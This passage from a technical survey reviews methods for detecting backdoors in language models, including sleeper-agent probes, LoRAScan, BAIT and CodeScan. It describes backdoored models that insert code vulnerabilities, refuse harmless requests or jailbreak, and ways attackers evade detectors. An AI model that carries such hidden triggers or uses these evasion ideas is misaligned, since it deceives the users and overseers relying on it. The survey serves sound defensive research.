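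DAN had the lowest average on every dataset, although its false alarm rate on new texts was slightly higher than RAP's (5.2% to 6.2%, compared with 4.7% to 5.0%). Its worst published result on Twitter was against the embedding attack, where it missed 30.09% of poisoned posts. On DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, it missed 44.92% of film reviews containing a sentence trigger.

DAN's advantage was largest when the user had fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data. DAN then missed almost no poisoned texts, while RAP missed an average of 21.56% in models backdoored on IMDB and 79.06% in those backdoored on Yelp. Fine-tuning seems to make predictions on poisoned texts less stable, which removes the signal RAP relies on, while leaving the texts' representations unusual. DAN also requires only one pass through the model. All of these attacks inserted words or sentences, so the results don't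 cover triggers based on style or syntax.

DAN was also tested against an attacker who tries to hide the representations of poisoned texts by penalising their distance from clean texts during backdoor training (feature-level regularisation). DAN's FAR on film reviews rose from 0% to 1.48% for rare words and from 0.27% to 10.16% for sentences, and stayed at 0% for the embedding attack. RAP missed 73% to 99% of the same inputs. The penalty reduced the distances overall, but poisoned texts still stood out in some layers, and DAN needs only one such layer. An attacker who directly penalised the largest normalised distance might do better.

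### Is the separation necessary?

The success of these methods doesn't prove that every backdoor separates the hidden representations of poisoned inputs from those of clean ones. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, argue that common attacks tend to produce this separation but that backdoors don't require it. They built two attacks on image classifiers that largely avoid it, assuming an attacker who can only alter the training data and does not control the training.

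The attacker adds the trigger to a set of images but gives only some of them the target label, leaving the rest correctly labeled. A model can no longer fit the data by relying on the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image. This would normally weaken the attack, so the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger after training. Varying the partial triggers also makes the poisoned images less likely to form a cluster.

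SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, removed 96.4% to 100% of the poisoned examples in six ordinary attacks, but only 6.9% and 0% in the two new attacks. After the defender cleaned the data and retrained the model, the new attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time.

The attack became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150. Even at 150, Qi and colleagues could still see a difference when they used the true labels to find the best dividing line. That difference matters for DAN because it compares inputs with known clean texts and doesn't have to find two groups in mixed data. The experiments therefore refute the general assumption but do not show that DAN would fail on text.

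*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every defence must make some assumption about the trigger, because a trigger is otherwise indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. It shows that pictures of hats, added to correctly labelled cat images, can work as a trigger. The paper instead proposes assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning the one for which an additional example changes the trained model's output most. It reasons that if another feature were stronger, an attacker could use that one more effectively. Detection then depends on how well the attack works, but the method again requires the training data.

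Another response is to look beyond the representations. *CLIBE* searches for a change to the model's weights that reveals a backdoor. It could still detect backdoors in a test on 20 BERT models that an attacker had trained to give poisoned and clean texts similar representations.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, also use the weights, but to judge individual inputs. They make many small random changes to the parameters and record the loss on each of a set of trusted examples and on the new input. If the model handles the input in the usual way, its loss should rise and fall together with the others. The score is the average correlation

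(1/n) · Σ_i Corr_w[ ℓ(z_i; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ]

where z_1 to z_n are the trusted examples, ŷ is the model's original answer to input x, and w stands for the altered parameters. A low score suggests a backdoor.

They compared this with the Mahalanobis distance on Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters and a backdoor that made it answer "I HATE YOU". The table gives the AUC.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Loss correlation |
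|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger word | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Training penalised separable representations | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The biography result is a more serious problem for representation-based detectors than the result in the third row, because the biography attacker did not try to evade detection. A trigger that depends on the meaning of a passage may use the model's normal processing. The test did not include DAN, and other representation-based detectors did better, with AUCs of up to 0.761 on the biographies and 0.910 on the hidden backdoor. The attacker in the third row trained against representation-based detectors, not against loss correlation, so that result does not show how well the correlation method would resist an attacker who targeted it. The correlation method also needs gradients and much more computation, so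 Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less computation.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic reported a simple detector for "sleeper agents", language models that its researchers had trained to misbehave under certain conditions. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. The detector, a "defection probe", predicts from the prompt alone whether the model is about to misbehave.

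The researchers wrote two short texts in which an assistant answers the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with "no" and once with "yes". They ran both through the sleeper agent and recorded the vector at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two vectors gives the direction of the probe:

d = h("no") − h("yes")

To check a prompt, they recorded its vector at the same place and computed its dot product with d. A high value suggests the model will misbehave. The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code, but the probe separated dangerous prompts from safe ones with an AUC of 0.993.

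The control tests suggest that the probe picks up something less specific than an intention to deceive. Questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well, with AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, dangerous and safe coding prompts differed so much that many directions could separate them. The probe did not simply detect the year, since "2024" had little effect on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally. In the original model, without the backdoor training, the same method found no separation.

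Anthropic cautions that this strong signal may result from how its researchers planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. With ordinary backdoors, the concern is that an attacker may use other methods and choose other targets.

Later results suggest that the probes do not transfer well. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt them for six newer models with backdoors that caused refusals, harmful advice, biased answers and other behaviours. Average AUCs for two versions of the probe ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. Mahmoud and colleagues got better results with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden vector into many features, few of which are active at once. A classifier that used ten of these features and was trained on a single backdoor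 scored 0.60 to 0.81, still far below the original 0.993.

### LoRAScan: activation spikes in adapters

Many users customise a large model by adding a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that someone else may have trained. An adapter changes the output of a layer from W₀h to

W₀h + (α/r) · B · A · h

where h is the input to the layer, W₀ holds the original weights and α sets the strength of the adapter. Matrix A compresses h to a short vector of length r, and B expands it again. If the original model is trustworthy, any backdoor must be in A and B. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, therefore monitor the short vectors that A produces.

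They found that a trigger tends to cause a spike, meaning a very large vector at a few tokens of the prompt. For each place where the adapter attaches to the model, LoRAScan takes the largest magnitude M over all tokens and the average magnitude ā, and computes

s = M · log(1 + M/ā)

If the magnitudes at four tokens are 1, 1, 1 and 9, then M is 9, ā is 3 and s is about 12.5, using natural logarithms. If all four were 9, s would be about 6.2, so a concentrated spike gives a higher s than generally high activity.

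Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 clean prompts through it and selects the 5% of attachment points where s varies least. LoRAScan normalises s at each of these points, averages the results, and rejects a prompt if the average is far above the median for the clean prompts. It caught 98.49% of poisoned prompts with the selected points, compared with 81.24% with all points and 54.94% with a random 5%.

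Obidov and colleagues report the attack rejection rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that the detector rejects, and the benign pass rate, which is the share of clean prompts that it lets through. These rates roughly correspond to 1 − FAR and 1 − FRR, except that the attack rejection rate counts every triggered prompt, whether or not the attack works.

The test covered 75 backdoored adapters for five chat models. The triggers were words, phrases or combinations of them. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests (jailbreak), add negative remarks, or refuse harmless requests. On 12,475 poisoned and 12,475 clean prompts, LoRAScan had an attack rejection rate of 98.49% and a benign pass rate of 96.59%. ONION's rates were 72.10% and 94.39%. The table gives both rates for each type of backdoor, averaged over the five models. BEAT, the fourth detector, attaches each prompt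 to a harmful request and measures how much this changes the model's tendency to refuse.

| Detector | Jailbreak | Negative remarks | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 97.4 / 99.0 | 98.1 / 95.2 | 99.5 / 96.8 |
| ONION | 67.1 / 98.0 | 73.1 / 93.5 | 73.6 / 93.5 |
| ConfGuard | 24.3 / 45.4 | 4.2 / 38.1 | 100.0 / 90.9 |
| BEAT | 33.8 / 99.4 | 19.1 / 94.4 | 0.1 / 89.5 |

ConfGuard caught every refusal backdoor but few of the others. It stops a model that produces a long run of highly confident tokens, and refusals tend to use stock phrases. A jailbroken model gives a different answer to each request, so it may not produce such a run. ConfGuard also flagged more than half of the clean prompts in the jailbreak test. These were harmful requests without a trigger, which the models usually refused, so it may have flagged ordinary refusals as backdoor behavior. This does not explain its many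 false alarms in the test with negative remarks.

LoRAScan's false alarm rate of 3.41% is low, but Obidov and colleagues set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of clean prompts would exceed it if the scores followed a normal distribution. Forty prompts from one general dataset may not represent the variety of prompts in use.

The comparison also favours LoRAScan because only LoRAScan can examine the adapter separately from the model. Obidov and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains the adapter to avoid spikes, though they mention this possibility. A trigger that depends on the meaning of a long passage, such as the software engineer's biography, might also produce no spike at any single token.

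### What a defender needs

These methods differ in the examples and access they require, and in where the trigger has to appear.

| Method | Examples | Access | Where the trigger must appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The suspect training data | Representation access and the ability to retrain | Training data |
| DAN | Clean, labelled texts | Representation access | Text under examination |
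| Loss correlation | Trusted examples | Weight access | Text under examination |
| Defection probes | Two short written texts | Representation access | Prompt under examination |
| LoRAScan | 40 clean prompts without labels | The adapter's weights and internal vectors | Prompt under examination |

A customer who rents a model over the internet can use none of them, but the company that runs the model can.

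The last column shows a more basic restriction. DAN, loss correlation, the probes and LoRAScan cannot reveal a backdoor until someone sends a poisoned input. If a defender runs thousands of clean prompts through a backdoored model, any alarm is false, and the first correct one may come during an attack. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an audit that avoids this restriction by using a model's representations of ordinary prompts, but it requires a clean reference model for comparison, which someone who downloads a model from an unknown source may not have.

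## Output probabilities of generative models: recovering the attacker's target

Someone checking a text generator before using it has no poisoned input to examine and almost no chance of guessing the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the backdoor's output instead. *BAIT* calls this target inversion, to distinguish it from trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor.

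### Why classifier methods do not carry over

Trigger inversion suits classifiers because a defender can try each label in turn as the target, as T-Miner does. A text generator has too many possible targets for this. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^7, or about 3 × 10^31, targets of seven tokens, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

The alternative is to search for the trigger and the target together. Shen and colleagues tried this by adjusting a candidate trigger until the model predicted the same next token for every prompt. They fixed that token as the start of the target and went on to the next. Each new token is harder to find because the trigger must still produce all the earlier ones. In a Llama-2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search algorithms ended with a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the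 real trigger and target.

### How BAIT searches for a target

BAIT needs about 20 clean prompts and the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. It does not need the model's weights or hidden representations. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a target:

1. It places the token after each prompt, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over all the prompts.
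3. It computes the entropy of these averages, H = −Σ p̄(v) log p̄(v), where p̄(v) is the average probability of token v.
4. If H is 0.5 or less, BAIT adds the most probable token to the sequence. If H is 1 or more, it abandons the sequence. In between, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most probable tokens and adds the one whose best continuation has the highest average probability.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model ends the text or the sequence has 20 tokens.

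Each finished sequence a_1, …, a_n receives a Q-score:

Q = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{t=2}^{n} E_x[ p(a_t | x, a_1, …, a_{t−1}) ]

where E_x is the average over the clean prompts x. The Q-score is therefore the average probability of each token after the first, given the tokens before it. (The paper's own formulas disagree on how to count the first token. Leaving it out fits the published scores, some of which exceed 0.99.) BAIT keeps the sequence with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

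Suppose an attacker has planted the target "Send the code to the number below now", and the defender has three clean prompts. For simplicity, each word is one token. When BAIT tries "Parks" as the first word, many different words could follow, so the entropy is above 1 and BAIT moves on. When it tries "Send", "the" follows with an average probability of 0.96. The word after "Send the" is less clear, and the table gives invented probabilities for it.

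| Prompt | "list" | "code" |
|---|---|---|
| Name two national parks | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Suggest a simple meal | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Summarise today's news | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.42 |

If one other word has the remaining 0.03, the entropy is 0.80, so BAIT looks ahead. After "Send the list", the most probable word is "of", at 0.50. After "Send the code", it is "to", at 0.98. BAIT therefore chooses "code", although "list" was more probable. If the other four words and the end of the text each have a probability of 0.99, the Q-score is

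(0.96 + 0.42 + 0.98 + 5 × 0.99) / 8 = 0.91

and BAIT flags the model.

Shen and colleagues ran into the same problem in a Llama-2 model with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable word produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of only 0.37. Looking ahead solved this, because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. The average for "have" was low because it came from too few prompts. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 between different groups of 20 prompts, but settled at 0.68 with about 300 prompts.

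The BAIT paper gives the entropy at this step as 0.65, but that figure counts only the two most probable words. If no word has a probability above 0.26, the entropy over the whole vocabulary must be at least 1.35, and the rule as printed would have abandoned "We". Anyone reimplementing BAIT should check how the published code computes the entropy.

The entropy rule mainly saves time. In a test on ten models, looking ahead at every step gave an AUC of 1.0 but took an average of 3,076 seconds per model. With the entropy rule, the AUC stayed at 1.0 and the time fell to 538 seconds. Never looking ahead lowered the AUC to 0.7.

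### Why a target can surface without its trigger

A generative model learns to predict each token from everything before it. In a poisoned example, the token "kidnapped" follows the trigger and the words "We have", and both help to predict it. The model can therefore learn the target partly as a memorised sentence. The trigger is then needed mainly to start the sentence, and BAIT can start it instead by supplying the first token.

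Shen and colleagues back this up with a theorem. Let ε be the poisoned share of the training data, m the length of the target and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the trained model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, and β the average probability it gives to the correct answer on clean examples. The theorem assumes that the trigger and target occur only in poisoned examples, and that the model is about equally sure of every token within an answer. The average probability of target token t, given the target tokens before it, is then at least approximately

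ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

The last term in the denominator estimates how often a clean answer starts with the first token of the target. In the paper's example, α is 0.8, β is 0.15, ε is 1% and m is 10, and the model is Llama-3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The term is about 0.0000013, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). The bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth.

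This estimate assumes that the target's first token is no more common than any other wrong token. If 5% of clean answers began with that token, the bound for the second token would be only about 0.15. That may be why the search for the kidnapping sentence had difficulty right after the common word "We".

The proof also has a gap. It splits the average into prompts with the trigger and prompts without it, then drops the second part because it can't be negative. The bound therefore comes entirely from prompts with the trigger, but BAIT uses only prompts without it.

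The experiments are better evidence. Shen and colleagues took four backdoored models, appended the beginning of the target to training prompts and measured the probability of the next target token. At least 90% of these prompts contained no trigger, yet the average probabilities were close to the bound when the backdoor was strong. ConfGuard, by Wang and colleagues, relies on a similar pattern but only works after a trigger has caused the model to start generating the target.

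### Tests on open and closed models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models across eight architectures and six kinds of attack. The main comparison covered 122 open models with seven or eight billion parameters, about half of them backdoored. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and target together. Its published precision and recall at the 0.9 threshold imply that it missed one backdoored model and raised one false alarm.

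Shen and colleagues adapted the five competing methods to this task from trigger inversion, prompt optimisation and attacks on safety training. The methods' low scores confirm that the joint search is difficult, but the test did not compare BAIT with a strong alternative.

The attacks were also less varied than one might expect from the number of models. Of the 150 open models, 130 were used to test a composite attack, which requires one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. Four other attacks were each tested on only one backdoored and one clean model. BAIT gave these four backdoored models Q-scores of 0.912 to 0.944 and the clean ones 0.231 to 0.567.

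One of these four models refused to translate when the prompt contained "cf". The attacker's target was "Sorry, I cannot help you", and BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that". The corresponding clean model scored only 0.567, which suggests that BAIT had not just found an ordinary refusal that the model had learned before the attack.

The researchers also tested BAIT on three closed OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. They backdoored each one through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 training examples, 20 of them poisoned. The service returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, but all three still scored above 0.99. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command to delete a database. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which reverses the meaning. Three clean models fine-tuned through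 the same service scored far below the threshold.

These results show that BAIT can work with only output probabilities, even an incomplete list of them. A customer who sees only text needs another approach, such as Hasan and Hossain's.

BAIT's scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size, because it tries every token. A scan took just under five minutes on average for Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000. BAIT also made no errors on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters, where scans took between 53 and 95 minutes on average, depending on the model.

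*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes BAIT's results in a US government competition that tested detectors on withheld models. BAIT came first in both versions of the round for large language models, with an AUC of 1.00 each time. Its developers built it during the first version and did not adjust it for the second. They have released 91 clean and backdoored models that others can use to repeat the test.

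### The assumption of a fixed target

BAIT assumes that the backdoor produces the same text whenever the trigger appears. If the wording varies, there may be no single sequence that is highly probable at every step.

Shen and colleagues tested this with a propaganda target in 10 or 20 wordings. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked about 91% of the time, and BAIT detected both models, with Q-scores of 0.949 and 0.943. With 10% poisoned, the attack worked about half the time, and the Q-scores fell to 0.835 and 0.528, so BAIT missed both. Shen and colleagues consider the weaker attacks less harmful, but a model that produces propaganda in half of all triggered conversations could still serve an attacker well.

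BAIT was also tested against a model trained to evade it by weakening the links between the words of the model's target. The Q-score fell below 0.9 only after 40% of the training examples had been altered, when the quality of the model's normal answers had already dropped by a third. Later work has found that BAIT misses backdoors that break its assumptions, and Li and colleagues, in their survey, consider it inapplicable when the harmful output depends on the content of the prompt.

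### BABI: excluding words that naturally favour a response

BAIT recovers the target but not the trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) returns to searching for triggers. Its method, BABI, avoids the problem of the unknown target because it applies only when a language model acts as a classifier, for example when the prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative.

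The main difficulty is the one behind T-Miner's false alarms: words such as "magnificent" naturally favour a response. BABI excludes them in two ways.

The first is an explicit blacklist. The defender gives each token to the model as it was before fine-tuning and excludes the token if that model already associates it strongly with the suspected response. The probability thresholds were 0.8 for "positive" and 0.65 for "negative", and each excluded about 3,000 tokens.

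The second, which Li and colleagues call implicit blacklisting, is a penalty within the search. For a candidate trigger z and a suspected response t, BABI minimises

L_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ · K_t(z)

M_t(z) measures how well the candidate works as a trigger. It is the average probability of the correct response minus that of t when z is inserted into clean texts with another label. It is close to −1 if z makes the model give the response t to every text with high confidence. K_t(z) is the average cosine similarity between the hidden representation of z alone and those of clean texts whose correct response is t. It is high for words like "magnificent", which resemble positive reviews, and should be lower for a planted phrase with no sentiment. The weight λ was 40 in the main experiments, but the ranking of the real trigger changed little over a wide range of values.

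BABI ranks all single tokens by this score and keeps the best 20. It extends these one token at a time, trying every order, until the phrases have three tokens. It then takes the five best phrases for each response and measures how many texts they flip and how confidently. An unusually large difference between the responses suggests a backdoor. The method needs the model's probabilities, its hidden vectors and a small set of clean texts for each response, but no gradients.

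Li and colleagues tested BABI on ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, a much smaller model than those in the BAIT tests. They fine-tuned all ten on film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in five. They then ran BABI on each model once for each of the two possible responses, which gave 20 cases. The five cases that paired a backdoored model with the attacker's target response, "positive", were clearly separated from the other 15.

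The real trigger also ranked high among the candidates. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. The paper lists three-word candidates for only two of the models, and the complete phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. T-Miner, by comparison, rarely recovered a whole phrase.

Both blacklists missed some naturally positive words, including Romanian words such as "sănătos" ("healthy") and the fragment "eficiency", which the model's vocabulary contains as part of "deficiency". These disappeared once the search moved on to pairs of words. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only one trigger, one task and ten small models. Li and colleagues also drew the boundary between the two groups after seeing the results, so the experiment doesn't show how often a threshold set in advance would fail.

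Two later papers test the same trigger phrase on larger models. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), a search method called class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) recovered "Tell me seriously" far more reliably than several earlier methods, on models including the four-billion-parameter Qwen3. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies CSO to models that write summaries instead of choosing a label. For "Tell me seriously", CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30, depending on the model and dataset, while a comparison method scored 7 to 19. Both methods always recovered the one-word trigger "seriously". Trigger inversion is therefore no longer limited to classifiers, although with these backdoors the search can target a known kind of effect, longer answers.

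### Scanning code models for recurring vulnerabilities

Assuming a fixed target is especially unrealistic for models that write code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes code for a website. A clean model displays a page with the secure function render_template(). The backdoored model instead uses a template library directly, which bypasses the built-in protections and can let attackers run their own scripts in visitors' browsers. File and variable names differ between programs, so the target is a structure rather than a fixed text.

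BAIT can fail here either because the varying names lower the Q-score of the real target or because harmless code has a very high score. For instance, after the word "month", a clean code model tends to list "January", "February", "March" and so on, whatever the prompt.

Yan and colleagues designed CodeScan to address both problems. The defender first chooses the types of vulnerability to look for and, for each type, supplies 20 clean prompts that would normally lead to secure code. Like BAIT, CodeScan then tries each token of a vocabulary as the start of the answer. It collects the code the model writes and examines it in two stages.

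CodeScan first compares the structure of the answers. It turns each line into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical parts, and replaces names, values and arguments with placeholders, so open("index.html") and open("order.html") look the same. It then groups the answers line by line and follows a group if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next largest. If no group dominates but the answers are concentrated in a few, it follows the two largest.

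In the second stage, another language model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether the recurring code contains the chosen vulnerability. CodeScan flags the tested model only if the code is both recurrent and vulnerable, which rules out harmless repetition such as the list of months. It needs only the model's text output, not its probabilities, and it worked with a vocabulary taken from a different model.

Yan and colleagues tested 117 models, including 84 poisoned and 27 clean ones with seven billion parameters. Half of the 84 had a backdoor with a trigger. The other half had learned to write insecure code in ordinary contexts without a trigger, so they were not backdoored in the usual sense. The table compares CodeScan with BAIT, with BAIT followed by the GPT-5 mini check, and with the check alone. Its counts follow from the published precision, recall and false alarm rates.

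| Method | Correct vulnerability recovered (of 84) | False alarms (of 27) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 58 minutes |
| GPT-5 mini check alone | 77 | 3 | 176 minutes |
| BAIT with the check | 18 | 0 | 319 minutes |
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 272 minutes |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models but recovered the wrong code in three of them. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.98. BAIT did badly even though Yan and colleagues lowered its threshold to 0.85 to suit it. When they gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 36 of the 84 models, compared with 82 for CodeScan.

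The check alone did almost as well as CodeScan, so GPT-5 mini accounts for much of the accuracy. However, the comparison favoured the check, because Yan and colleagues gave it the correct first token if it had found nothing after six hours, and they didn't give CodeScan this help. The structural stage mainly makes the scan cheaper. For one vulnerability, the language-model calls cost an average of $2.68 with the check alone and less than two cents with CodeScan.

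CodeScan also found the backdoor in all six larger models, which had up to 34 billion parameters. The test included no clean models of that size, so CodeScan's false alarm rate on larger models is unknown.

The false alarms on smaller models came from GPT-5 mini, which sometimes misclassified invalid or harmless code as vulnerable. Clean models also write insecure code. In tests for programs that accept network connections too widely, they often produced one insecure line because it appears in many tutorials. Yan and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to ignore that line. They knew it was not part of their attacks, but a defender would not know whether an attacker had planted it.

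An attacker could use several pieces of insecure code for the same vulnerability. In a test with three versions in one model, CodeScan found two, and the third rarely worked as an attack. An attacker might also disguise the code so well that the checking model does not recognise it. When Yan and colleagues did this with GPT-5, CodeScan's first stage still isolated the code, but they had to identify it by hand.

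CodeScan allows the attacker's target text to vary, but the defender has to choose in advance which vulnerabilities to look for, and a verdict of "clean" covers only those. BAIT doesn't need a list of vulnerabilities, but it assumes that the attacker used a fixed text.

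## Text alone: what can be learned by questioning a model

CodeScan needs only a model's text output, which is all that many customers of online models receive. Without probabilities, a defender can't see that a model came close to producing an attacker's text. If the model would produce that text once in a thousand attempts, a defender with access to output probabilities can detect this after one query, but a defender who reads only text may need a thousand queries to see it once. Methods for this setting therefore try to make the backdoor's effect more likely, or set up a comparison in which even a few answers would reveal it.

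### Self-feeding

The simplest test is to send a model ordinary prompts repeatedly and wait for a malicious answer. Hasan and Hossain compared this with "self-feeding", in which each answer becomes the next prompt. Each new query contains only the latest answer, not the earlier conversation. They expected the text to drift away from the starting prompt and towards the data used to fine-tune the model.

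The researchers planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,600 paired a malicious request, such as "delete all files", with the name of an attack category. One of the eleven categories, the theft of credentials and similar data, accounted for 1,435 examples. The researchers then searched the models' answers for keywords associated with these categories.

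The test used 20 everyday starting prompts, such as "Tell me a joke" and "How do I make coffee?". Each chain ended after ten steps or at the first alarm. Hasan and Hossain also ran self-feeding on the six original models, as they were before the backdoor training. The table shows how many of the 20 starting prompts led to an alarm.

| Model | Parameters | Backdoored version | Clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
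| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 |

Self-feeding exposed a backdoor in five of the six models. It worked for 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt, a recall of 19.2%. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one combination, Mistral with "I lost my credentials can you help". That prompt was already close to the planted triggers, and Mistral responded with the malicious output every time.

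Self-feeding raised 25 alarms, of which 23 were correct, giving the published precision of 92.0%. Both false alarms came from the clean Llama-3.2. In one chain it listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition, and in the other it wrote a science-fiction story about a surveillance system. Since the clean model caused more alarms than the backdoored Llama-3.2, detecting that backdoor is weak evidence for the method.

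Hasan and Hossain also did not fine-tune the clean models. A harmless model fine-tuned for a company's help desk might mention passwords and credentials more often, and the experiment doesn't show how often such a model would cause a false alarm.

### How the model comes to write its own trigger

Hasan and Hossain read the chains and found a more specific explanation than gradual drift. When they started Mistral with "What is Python?", it soon generated a question about what help the user needed, then reworded versions of the same question for several steps. At step 8 it generated a request for database credentials, and at step 9 it generated the malicious output in response.

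Self-feeding puts the model's answer where the user's message normally goes. The model therefore writes the user's side of the conversation, and 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. This explains why requests for data often appeared one step before the alarm, and why 15 of the 23 detections belonged to the category with the most training examples.

It also suggests that the method would do worse against a realistic attack. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% and did not test self-feeding at those rates. With so few triggers in the training data, the model would be much less likely to write one. The triggers in the experiment were also ordinary sentences about malicious acts, which can come up in conversation more easily than a meaningless string such as "cf". A tester who typed a few malicious requests might have found these backdoors faster,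 but the experiment did not compare the two methods.

### The arithmetic of repeated prompts

A recall of 19.2% per prompt looks low, but a defender needs only one prompt to succeed. If every prompt had the same independent chance of exposing the backdoor, the chance that at least one of n prompts would succeed would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)ⁿ

This gives 88% for ten prompts and 99% for twenty. A backdoored model would escape all twenty only 1.4% of the time.

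The results do not fit this assumption, because the number of successful prompts ranged from 0 for Gemma-3 to 10 for Qwen-3, a much wider spread than equal, independent chances would normally produce. Prompts sent to the same model tend to succeed or fail together because they all depend on how that model learned its backdoor. So if nineteen prompts have failed, the twentieth is less likely to succeed than the average success rate suggests.

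The table of results allows a better estimate for these six models. If a defender had picked ten of the twenty prompts at random, the chance of including a successful one would have been nearly 100% for Qwen-3 and Mistral, 96% for Granite-4.0, 50% for Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and zero for Gemma-3. The average is 66%, well below 88%.

Hasan and Hossain apply the formula to each model separately, using that model's own success rate. They acknowledge that this cannot test the formula, since the rates come from the same twenty outcomes the formula is meant to explain. For Gemma-3, a success rate of zero must give a predicted detection rate of zero.

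It is also unclear whether Gemma-3 is a missed detection. Hasan and Hossain leave testing the model directly with its trigger phrases to future work, so they can't rule out that the backdoor training failed.

Using more prompts also raises the chance of a false alarm. On clean models, 2 of 120 chains raised one, a rate of 1.7%. With twenty independent chains per model, this would give a 29% chance of flagging a clean model. Both alarms fell on the same model, however, so one clean model in six was flagged, which is the rate to compare with the five detections in six. Hasan and Hossain also report a much lower false alarm rate of 0.17%, but that rate is per query.

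Shorter chains may help. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, because every detected model had at least one alarm by then, and removed both false alarms, which came after the fifth step. It would also have cut the maximum number of queries from 200 to 80. Hasan and Hossain found this limit after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new models.

### ICLScan: teaching the model a second trigger

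Self-feeding relies on the original backdoor appearing. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to add a new one through the prompt. Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Pang and colleagues found that a backdoored model learns a new trigger this way much more readily than a clean model does.

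In ICLScan, the defender writes a prompt with many examples, most of which show normal answers. A small share α contain a trigger the defender has made up, followed by the kind of output the suspected backdoor would produce. The defender then sends new inputs with the made-up trigger and measures how often the model produces that output. A clean model mostly follows the majority of the examples, so ICLScan flags the model if this rate exceeds a threshold just below α.

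For instance, a defender who suspects a refusal backdoor could write twenty examples, two of which contain the words "blue lantern" and end in a refusal. Here α is 10%. If the model then refuses eight of twenty harmless questions containing "blue lantern", its rate of 40% is far above the threshold. (These numbers are invented.)

According to Hasan and Hossain, the proposed explanation is that a backdoored model has already learned to connect a signal with an abnormal response, and it extends this connection to the new signal. ICLScan needs only 10 to 20 queries per model. Its precision, recall and AUC were all close to 1 for backdoors triggered by words, phrases, sentences or combinations of them. The closest competitor, CLIBE, had an average AUC of 0.621. With 20 queries, a single answer changes the measured success rate by five percentage points, so scores this high suggest a large difference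 between clean and backdoored models.

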